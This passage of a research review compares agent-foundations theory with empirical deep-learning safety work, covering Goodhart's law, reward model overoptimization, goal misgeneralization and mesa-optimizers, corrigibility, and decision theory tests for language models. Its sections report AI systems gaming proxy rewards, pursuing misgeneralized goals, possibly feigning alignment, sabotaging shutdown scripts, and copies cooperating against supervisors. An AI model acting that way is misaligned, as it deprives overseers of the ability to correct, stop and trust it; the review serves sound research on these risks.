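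Small errors in an argument compound quickly. If each step is right 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, three steps are all right only about half the time. At 99.9% per step, a hundred steps are all right about 90% of the time. Shah therefore expects a rough theory of rationality, like theories of why England industrialized first, to support conclusions about closely related questions and little else. To illustrate what a precise theory would allow, Rice and Manheim use economists' attempt to explain whole economies by individual choices, starting from personal preferences and moving through trade and markets to inflation and recessions. They leave open how far economists succeeded.

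Demski answered that biologists have built on the concept of fitness too. The theory of kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so a gene for helping them can spread if the help benefits the sibling more than twice as much as it harms the helper. Shah replied that such theories work because biologists can estimate fitness well enough in the cases they study, and the equations then give precise predictions. By this standard, a theory of agents needs quantities that researchers can measure in a real network. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is one candidate, but its score depends on which goals people consider.

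Demski also thinks that an argument for safety doesn't have to be a long chain of predictions. Engineers in computer security look for an argument that depends on few assumptions, all very likely, instead of trying to model every attacker exactly. The security of the one-time pad, for example, depends only on how people choose and handle the key. But a similar argument about a trained network would need an assumption that connects the theory to the network, such as that the network has a goal in the theory's sense. Shah doubts that people can make this connection reliably, and nobody has yet done so for a large language model.

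John Wentworth hopes to avoid the chain by summarizing the network directly, much as statistical mechanics summarizes a gas. In a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, he grants that statistical mechanics logically adds nothing, because physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics. In practice, they couldn't predict much of interest without it. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but to find its pressure P, a physicist needs only the number of molecules N, the temperature T, the volume V and a constant k:

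P = NkT/V = (2.5 × 10²²) × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 293 / 0.001 ≈ 101,000 pascals

Developers know the low-level laws of their networks, since they can read every weight and repeat every calculation. They lack quantities, like temperature for a gas, that would sum up what matters about a network's goals. Nobody yet has a theory with such quantities, but one would describe the network in a single step, so Shah's objection wouldn't apply to it.

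### Axioms and the repair of real systems

Daniel Dewey raised a more practical problem in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He expected HRAD to produce axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning. He found no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or design a system that avoids one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction are very close to what HRAD aims for, but they didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making.

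In theory, one might describe a recurrent neural network that learns to predict the next piece of its input as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Dewey doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network works or might fail. Approximations can also lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. A logical inductor, for example, has its guarantees because its algorithm eventually takes every efficient trader into account. A program that considered only a thousand traders would run faster, but some other trader might be able to exploit it forever.

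Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through possible sequences of moves. He considered the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes better examples of useful basic theory. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods even though they cannot run an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. Bayesian theory is a fair precedent for a theory that influences practice indirectly, but anyone can apply Bayes's theorem by hand to a problem with two hypotheses, whereas there is no way to focus a logical inductor on a single question.

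Soares had already discussed a related objection after Open Philanthropy asked experts to review MIRI's papers. One reviewer expected AI agents to rely on heuristics, rough methods that usually work, and to use logic only where it helped. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI's researchers imagined designing an aligned system with a computer as big as Jupiter and studied the obstacles that remained, rather than looking for practical algorithms. Soares argued that if a method wouldn't work, heuristics that approximate it probably won't work well either.

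Whether this is true of a trained network depends on what the network approximates. The agent in the five-and-ten problem fails because it acts on proofs about its own choices. A network that has learned to pick up the larger bill isn't an approximation of that agent, so it doesn't inherit the problem. Soares himself mostly agreed with another reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't have the trouble with self-reference that logical systems do, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He wanted to turn this intuition into a theory.

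Another reviewer questioned whether the research was about safety. A paper on logical uncertainty guaranteed that a reasoner would eventually use certain patterns, but a system that never notices these patterns could still be safe if it is suitably unsure about what it can't prove. For example, a system that gives every unproved statement about the digits of π a probability of 10% may be bad at mathematics, but this alone doesn't make it dangerous.

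Soares thought he and the reviewers disagreed about how hard it would be to align early smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of them, not about how well people would understand those systems by default. He was also more confident than they were that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. That has not happened so far, since nearly all leading AI systems are still neural networks.

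### Dewey's two estimates

Dewey estimated that if HRAD reached a high level of maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems around the time when any advanced AI became possible. He lowered the estimate to about 10% if people did a reasonable amount of other research, because he thought that training systems to reason in ways people approve of would leave little for HRAD to add. He considered the 10% estimate the relevant one for decisions.

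Neither estimate includes the chance that HRAD would mature. If that chance were 30%, for example, the research would have only a 3% chance of both maturing and helping significantly. Dewey would have been more pessimistic without the opinions of MIRI's staff, whose record of thinking about AI risk he respected. He thought it would be a mistake to assign only a 1% chance to their views being closer to the truth than his. He was also excited to support at least some HRAD work because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this.

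Dewey said that much of the chance he gave to HRAD applying at all came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the systems of 2017, so the continued success of neural networks is a reason to lower that estimate. Current language models resemble HRAD's agents in one respect, because they can reason in words about themselves and copies of themselves, but this doesn't mean that HRAD's axioms describe how they do it.

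Dewey also thought that trying to apply complete axiomatic descriptions to existing systems would be very informative, and was the most likely way to make him more optimistic. The work on world models is the closest thing to a successful attempt, but it starts from an agent's competence, not from a complete description of reasoning. The researchers also didn't use it to find or fix a safety problem, the kind of success Dewey had looked for.

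### Outside opinion

For its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to choose five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews, and Dewey studied the agenda separately. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) covers the three finished papers.

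The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a theorem prover that reasons about its own kind of proof, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

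The review was unusually thorough but had limits. At the funder's request, the selection favoured newer staff. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. The fifth result, logical induction, had not been written up, and MIRI asked the funder to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation in person, so it got no outside review, although it is probably MIRI's strongest result.

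Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000 instead. The funder wasn't sure its assessment was right, wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. In October 2017, it recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

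Open Philanthropy increased its funding mainly because of one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone as qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had now funded several other groups. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It later added about $2.65 million over two years and judged the basic advantages and disadvantages much as before. The grants therefore don't show that Open Philanthropy had come to reject the criticism.

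The 2017 review weakens one of Dewey's arguments. He had wondered whether few AI researchers supported HRAD only because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He believed something like this had happened in philosophy, where few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory although he thought it was a significant step forward. But he based this mostly on conversations with the few philosophers he knew had studied the theory seriously, and he had no comparable evidence from AI researchers about HRAD. A few months later, one AI researcher had given a favourable view of HRAD, but this is little support compared with the doubts of four advisers.

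More recent opinion comes from the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. They multiplied each area's average rating for importance by its average rating for tractability, both on a scale from 1 to 5, and used the product to rank the 76 areas with enough answers. The table shows the areas closest to agent foundations and some others for comparison.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
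|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new capabilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Making evaluations more robust | 25 | 3.80 | 4.07 | 15 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Analysis of features and circuits inside networks | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6 to 7 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 |
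| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 |

Decision theory scored almost as high for importance as making evaluations more robust. It ranked lower mostly because it scored lower for tractability, a measure that puts slower research at a disadvantage. Embedded agency came just ahead of the analysis of features and circuits, which deals directly with trained networks. The respondents therefore didn't treat agent foundations as uniquely useless. But they chose which categories to rate according to their own expertise, so some of those who rated decision theory and embedded agency may have worked on them.

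### A science of deep learning

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* mainly argues that agent foundations assumes too little. Researchers can observe only existing systems, so they have to make assumptions about future ones. The more they assume, the more they can prove or test, but their results may be worthless if an assumption is false. Suppose one project would apply to 95% of possible future systems but has a 2% chance of finding anything useful. Its chance of helping is 1.9%. A project that would apply to 70% of them and has a 10% chance of finding something useful has a 7% chance of helping.

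The essay argues that expecting future systems to resemble the language models of 2023 assumes too much, while expecting only agents of some kind assumes too little. It proposes an intermediate assumption, that future systems will be neural networks. This may also be safer than assuming they will maximize expected utility, because people disagree about whether that model will ever describe AI well. Researchers would then look for general facts about how networks learn, which might still hold when particular alignment methods fail.

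One example is the quantization model of neural scaling, from Max Tegmark's laboratory, in which a network learns many separate skills, or "quanta", and tends to learn the most useful ones first. If the most useful skill reduces the network's error by 1, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/9, and the kth by 1/k², the remaining error is about 0.095 after 10 skills and about 0.010 after 100. Each tenfold increase in skills cuts the error to roughly a tenth, so the error falls along a smooth curve even though the network learns one skill at a time.

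If the model is right, it counts against one version of the sharp left turn, in which a small set of skills suddenly makes a network generally intelligent. Those skills would be so useful that the network would have learned them early in training. But this assumes the skills are useful from the start. If some help only in combination with many others, a network could still learn them late and improve abruptly.

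The lottery ticket hypothesis comes from experiments in which researchers trained an image network and removed most of its connections. They reset the remaining weights to the values they had before training, then trained the smaller network. It performed about as well as the full network at 20% of the size. In other work, researchers used singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to find parts of a network that represent different ways of generalizing from the same training data. If people could control which of these a network relies on, they might prevent it from learning the wrong goal. According to the essay, other researchers have disputed the conclusions drawn from such findings.

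The author also argues that agent foundations can't help much with unintended goals that arise in training, because these goals result from one way of building AI and not from the nature of agents. Demski and Garrabrant did describe this problem, under the name "subsystem alignment". But predicting which goal a network will acquire requires knowing what kinds of solutions gradient descent favours, and no theory of ideal agents contains this information. The author admits that a science of deep learning couldn't help people construct an ideal utility function.

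This research can also reduce confusion, so it competes directly with agent foundations. Rice and Manheim cite Ngo's point that machine learning safety research also involves deconfusion, and they mention cognitive psychology as another possible source. For example, if experiments confirmed the quantization model, they could settle part of the argument about sudden jumps in ability, which people have so far conducted mostly by analogy. The survey only partly supports this alternative. Its raters ranked forecasting how capabilities emerge first and the more mathematical study of deep learning near the bottom, with only three raters for each area.

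### When the architecture changes

A commenter on the essay guesses that agent foundations researchers would respond that human values have to survive two changes. First, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, becomes more intelligent than people. Then an aligned transformer creates something quite different, such as a hand-coded search program or a network that learns by the same rules as a human brain. Stopping progress before the second change would be just as hard as stopping it now, so alignment can't depend on the properties of transformers.

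This is a good reason to want a more general theory eventually, but people may not have to develop it themselves. An aligned transformer could do the research, and it would know much more than today's researchers about the system it was going to build. Soares and Fallenstein object to leaving such problems to AI because it might deceive its programmers, but that objection wouldn't apply to a fully aligned system. The commenter's argument is stronger if the first system is aligned well enough to do useful work under supervision, but not well enough for people to safely trust it to design its successor.

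David Manheim defends foundational research on similar grounds. He expects that methods for aligning the first AGI won't be enough for systems far more intelligent than people. He doesn't want practical work to suffer, but thinks foundational research competes with it less than critics assume. When he wrote, he didn't think a lack of money was holding back research on the safety of language models, or that all the mathematicians who might work on foundations were equally suited to machine learning. His argument supports only a modest investment, though, because it doesn't show that the theory will succeed.

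Another defender, a mathematician, compares agent foundations to quantum mechanics. Physicists' intuitions failed at very small scales, so they had to rely on mathematics. He expects intuitions about today's models to fail in the same way for much more powerful ones. Physicists could test quantum mechanics at the scales it described, but nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence.

The case for studying neural networks first has become stronger since 2017, because nearly all leading systems are still based on them, but this is not evidence about what those systems might build later. To help in both cases, a result would have to apply to a trained network and to its successor, whatever the successor is made of. The theorem about world models comes close, but it concerns what an agent knows, and a theory that kept human values safe through a change of architecture would have to cover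 what the agent wants.

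## What research on deep learning has taken over

Defenders of foundational research often say that machine learning safety researchers study problems that theorists identified years earlier. When one defender made this claim online and readers asked for examples, he named goal misgeneralization, which he said theorists had predicted as a case of Goodhart's law, and research on the inner workings of networks, much of which aims to catch future deception. A sceptic answered that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law wasn't mathematical, so it gave no reason to expect much from mathematical research in particular. The defender thought the sceptic was reading "mathematical" too narrowly.

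To judge such claims, it helps to distinguish three ways in which research on deep learning can draw on a theory:

- Borrowed word: researchers use a term from the theory to describe or interpret something they were already studying.
- Designed experiment: researchers build an experiment to look for something the theory describes.
- Used result: researchers rely on a theorem or a method that came out of the theory.

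A result that empirical researchers used may still have made little difference if they would have found it anyway. Dates, citations and parallel discoveries give some indication of whether they would have, but we can't know for certain.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) expand on an earlier post by Garrabrant and distinguish four ways a proxy, the measure that stands in for a goal, can stop tracking that goal. They admit that their categories don't match what Goodhart discussed.

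| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise | A coach picks basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Strong selection leads to cases where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship | Someone uses a wind-speed model to place so many windmills that they slow the wind |
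| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the choice of proxy | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The regressional variant is the simplest. Suppose that a proxy equals an option's true value plus independent noise, that both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and that they have the same variance. The expected value of an option that scores 10 is then

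10 × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise)) = 10 × 1/2 = 5

On average, half the score is luck. If the noise had three times the variance of the value, a score of 10 would predict a value of only 2.5. Demski and Garrabrant call this the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the variances can use Bayes's theorem to correct the estimate. The correction doesn't make the proxy more accurate, but an option that scores 20 still has a higher expected value than one that scores 10, so this kind of noise makes the gains from optimization smaller than the scores suggest without making optimization harmful.

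Extremal failures can be much worse. Suppose the quality of an answer with L words is L − L²/1,000. Someone who has seen only answers up to 100 words long might conclude that quality equals length, since a 100-word answer has a quality of 90. But quality peaks at 500 words, and a 1,000-word answer has a quality of zero even though its score on the proxy, length, is 1,000. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where people have learned the correct relationship for the cases they observed but a different one holds elsewhere.

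Causal failures can happen even when no one is mistaken about how the system works. A teacher who trains pupils in test-taking skills may raise their scores on two tests, but the score on one will then be a worse predictor of the score on the other. A teacher who changes the grades makes them useless as a measure of learning.

### Over-optimized reward models

Developers who train language models with human feedback usually can't ask people about every answer, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimize the language model for a high predicted reward. The reward model is a proxy for human preferences, so Goodhart's law applies.

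Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

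They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights. In both cases, the researchers measured how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original one by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new distribution makes its own answers than the old one did. For best-of-n sampling this is

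KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the optimization method and on the proxy's size and training data. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers it falls to 0.53, even though the proxy scores the chosen answers higher than before.

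Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

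Gao and colleagues used the four variants to interpret these results. They matched regressional errors to the constant α, because these errors make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Ordinary noise cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, so they attributed the decline mainly to extremal failures, in which the language model moves towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. They associated these failures with β. They expected causal failures to look much like regressional ones. Their models were too weak for adversarial failures, in which the language model deliberately manipulates the proxy, and they warned that the formulas might break down for models that can do this.

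The distinction also matters when developers periodically collect new human judgements and train a new reward model, because retraining reduces the extremal losses in β but not the regressional losses in α. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds raises the gold score after reinforcement learning by βd ln k. With β = 0.2 and d = 2, ten rounds add 0.92. This calculation assumes that both constants stay the same from round to round, and it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

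On the scale, the taxonomy is a borrowed word, though an unusually useful one. Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying different curves on the data, then used the taxonomy to help explain them. They would probably have done the experiment without it. Goodhart's law came from economics, and they note that people had often observed over-optimization but had not measured it carefully because of the cost.

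### Later theories of over-optimization

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimize, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. The paper replaces the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

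El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimization is merely useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. In the example with equal variances, a higher score always predicts a higher value if the noise is normally distributed. But if the noise occasionally takes enormous values and the true value doesn't, an extremely high score is almost certainly an error and predicts little more than an average value. Options with moderately high scores would then be the better choice.

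Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address a question that Gao and colleagues left open, namely how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, the limit is 4.2σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises it by less than a quarter. Developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, since optimizing harder risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

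Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold model compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers across 1,000 prompts. A curve of the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Aouad and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the definition of over-optimization, but their proof uses information theory and doesn't depend on the four variants of Goodhart's law. Over-optimization has become a standard topic in machine learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a section on Goodhart's law that credits Gao and colleagues with the main finding, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) bases its definitions on the gap between a proxy reward and the true objective. The taxonomy has also spread beyond safety research. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem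 for AI* (2020) restates all four variants, then describes real organizations that relied too heavily on metrics.

### From mesa-optimizers to goal misgeneralization

The link is stronger for Demski and Garrabrant's problem of subsystem alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) puts this problem in machine learning terms. MIRI supported the research, and Garrabrant was one of the paper's five authors.

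"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on how the system works inside, while Yudkowsky's measure depends only on results. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the bottle cap is not, because nothing in it searches.

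Training uses a base optimizer, usually gradient descent, to choose among possible networks according to a criterion called the base objective. If the resulting network itself searches according to an objective, the network is called a mesa-optimizer and its objective is called the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

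In their example, an agent learns to find doors in a maze, and every door it sees in training is red. An agent whose objective is to reach doors would behave the same in training as one whose objective is to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere.

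Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into experiments. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could handle levels they hadn't seen before, and the coin was always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

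They found similar failures in three other environments:

- An agent learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent received a reward only for opening chests, which took keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them.

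In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) give exact figures for the original game. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. They also tested a baseline agent that always moves right, sometimes while jumping, and two versions of their own method, ACE, which looks for different goals that would explain the same training rewards.

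| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the goals | 71.70% |

The standard agent got the coin in most levels, but mostly because the coin was on its path. Its small advantage over the baseline probably comes from avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it. ACE identified that the reward could have been for reaching either the coin or the right-hand side, and a person could resolve the ambiguity with a single answer. This closely resembles what Soares and Fallenstein asked for in 2014, a system that detects ambiguities in its examples and requests clarification. But ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong's company developed and tested it, so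 the result needs independent confirmation.

Developers may be able to address the problem with simpler changes to the training data. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent learned to find the coin anywhere if the coin's position varied within the last 20% of the level during training. These changes don't require a theory of agency, but developers do have to know which features to vary. That is easy with CoinRun because the researchers created the ambiguity themselves.

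The work on goal misgeneralization is a clear case of designed experiments. Langosco and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues' paper, and they based one of their mazes on a later suggestion by Hubinger. However, the experiments don't show that mesa-optimizers exist, because an agent that has only learned to press "right" and jump over obstacles would fail in the same way as one that searches for the best route to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour and ask whether a goal explains the agent's behaviour better than a fixed program does, which is close to later measures of goal-directedness.

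Empirical researchers might have run these experiments anyway, because they already knew that trained systems can rely on the wrong features. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a second MIRI agenda aimed at machine learning, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell an old story about a network that seemed to distinguish American from Soviet tanks but had learned to distinguish cloudy from sunny days. They also note that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda written mostly by machine learning researchers, describes nearly the same problem under a different name. The two agendas were not fully independent, because conversations with Paul Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems*, inspired some of MIRI's topics.

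Empirical researchers would therefore probably have discovered agents that ignore the coin, but they might have treated this as one more failure to generalize, without separating an agent that becomes incompetent from one that competently does the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues say no earlier academic work had focused on this distinction, which matters because an incompetent agent is usually less dangerous. Theorists can claim some credit for making researchers look for the distinction.

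The concept has since become part of the field's vocabulary. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety lists goals that fail to generalize among the standard problems a research programme may address. It also lists the absence of mesa-optimizers among the assumptions behind the largest line of work, in which companies improve current models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs. This work involves the equivalent of more than 500 people working full-time. Hubinger and colleagues' idea that a trained system could pretend to share its developers' objective has led to many experiments on deception in language models.

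### An agent that accepts shutdown

The shutdown problem began as pure theory. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, gave a formal version of it. The agent had to obey its shutdown button, leave the button alone, and build only successors that do the same.

Suppose the agent's normal work has a utility of 10 and shutting down has a utility of 0. If there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, the agent expects 5, so it has a strong reason to disable the button. Suppose its designers instead add a bonus to the utility of shutting down that exactly makes up the difference. With N for the expected utility of normal work if nobody presses the button, S for the expected utility of shutting down if somebody does, and p for the probability of a press, the agent expects

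(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N

The result no longer depends on p, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press or causing one. But this creates another problem, because the agent now considers only what happens if nobody presses the button. If the wire from the button is broken and repairing it would lower the result from 10 to 9.9, the agent leaves it broken. It also has no reason to build successors that respond to the button.

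Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. Such an agent prefers some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. It should then work well for as long as it runs, but not give up anything to run for longer.

Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in 2024. The agents moved around small grids and collected coins, and they could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The reward for each round depended on the share of the available coins the agent collected, given how long it ran. It also shrank each time the agent repeated a running time it had already chosen in the same series of rounds. Suppose, to simplify, that each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9 and that the agent collects every coin it can. Over four rounds, an agent that always delays its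 shutdown earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44

If the agent tosses a coin in each round to decide whether to delay, it earns 3.71 on average. It can't alternate because it doesn't remember earlier rounds, so random choice is the best it can do.

The agents learned to choose almost randomly between shorter and longer running times, and still collected coins effectively either way. Agents with an ordinary reward consistently chose one running time. This shows that the training method works on very simple agents, but not that choosing randomly in training will make a capable agent unwilling to resist shutdown elsewhere, which Thornley derives from further assumptions. Wentworth and Lorell's work also challenges this approach. They argue that agents with incomplete preferences often have reason to commit to a policy that completes those preferences, so a capable agent might give up the gap in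 its preferences that makes it safe.

Researchers have also tested how language models respond to shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Part of the behaviour may have come from confusion about conflicting instructions, but a reliable shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on how carefully its instructions are worded.

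Thornley's method applies a theoretical result, since its reward function comes directly from the theory of incomplete preferences. The tests on language models are designed experiments. Empirical researchers would very likely have run something similar anyway, because any company that lets a model act on a computer has to know whether it can stop the model, but they probably wouldn't have invented a reward for choosing at random how long to run. The more common approach is closer to engineering. Arb Research describes work on corrigibility that assumes companies will build AGI with something like current methods, and tries to explain why following instructions isn't enough and to design warning signals for bad behaviour.

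### Newcomb's problem for language models

MIRI's decision theory grew out of puzzles in which someone predicts what an agent will do. In the best known, Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either only a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and agents who take both receive $11,000.

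Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The closed box's contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so this theory recommends taking both.

Copies of a language model that interact with one another are in a similar position, because each copy's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues therefore published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. Some have an answer that all decision theorists accept, and test whether a model understands the situation. Others are about cases where the theories disagree, and test the model's attitude.

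Attitudes differed considerably between models, but each model's attitude was fairly consistent across types of questions. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also tended to favour evidential decision theory. An agent that reasons this way will cooperate with its copy in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so this tendency might help copies of a model cooperate, including against the people who are supposed to supervise them.

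As with other questionnaires, a model may not act on the answers it gives. The correlation with ability also doesn't show that better reasoning leads to evidential decision theory, since more capable models may have been trained on different data or fine-tuned differently.

This is another designed experiment, and engineers would have been unlikely to think of it without some knowledge of decision theory. They could have learned that without MIRI, because philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem since 1969. MIRI mostly argued that the problem matters for AI. Arb Research lists Oesterheld among those who now work on strategic interaction between AI systems. The review contrasts this work with the traditional focus on idealized decision theory and single agents, and describes a need for more realistic models.

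### Belief states inside transformers

A theory of ideal prediction has also been successful in describing real networks. Suppose a source is in one of two hidden states, A or B. It outputs a 1 with a probability of 90% in state A and 20% in state B. An observer who considers both states equally likely and then sees a 1 should update the probability of A to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

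The observer's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. As the observer sees more symbols and the source keeps changing its state, the belief state moves around the triangle. For some sources, the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

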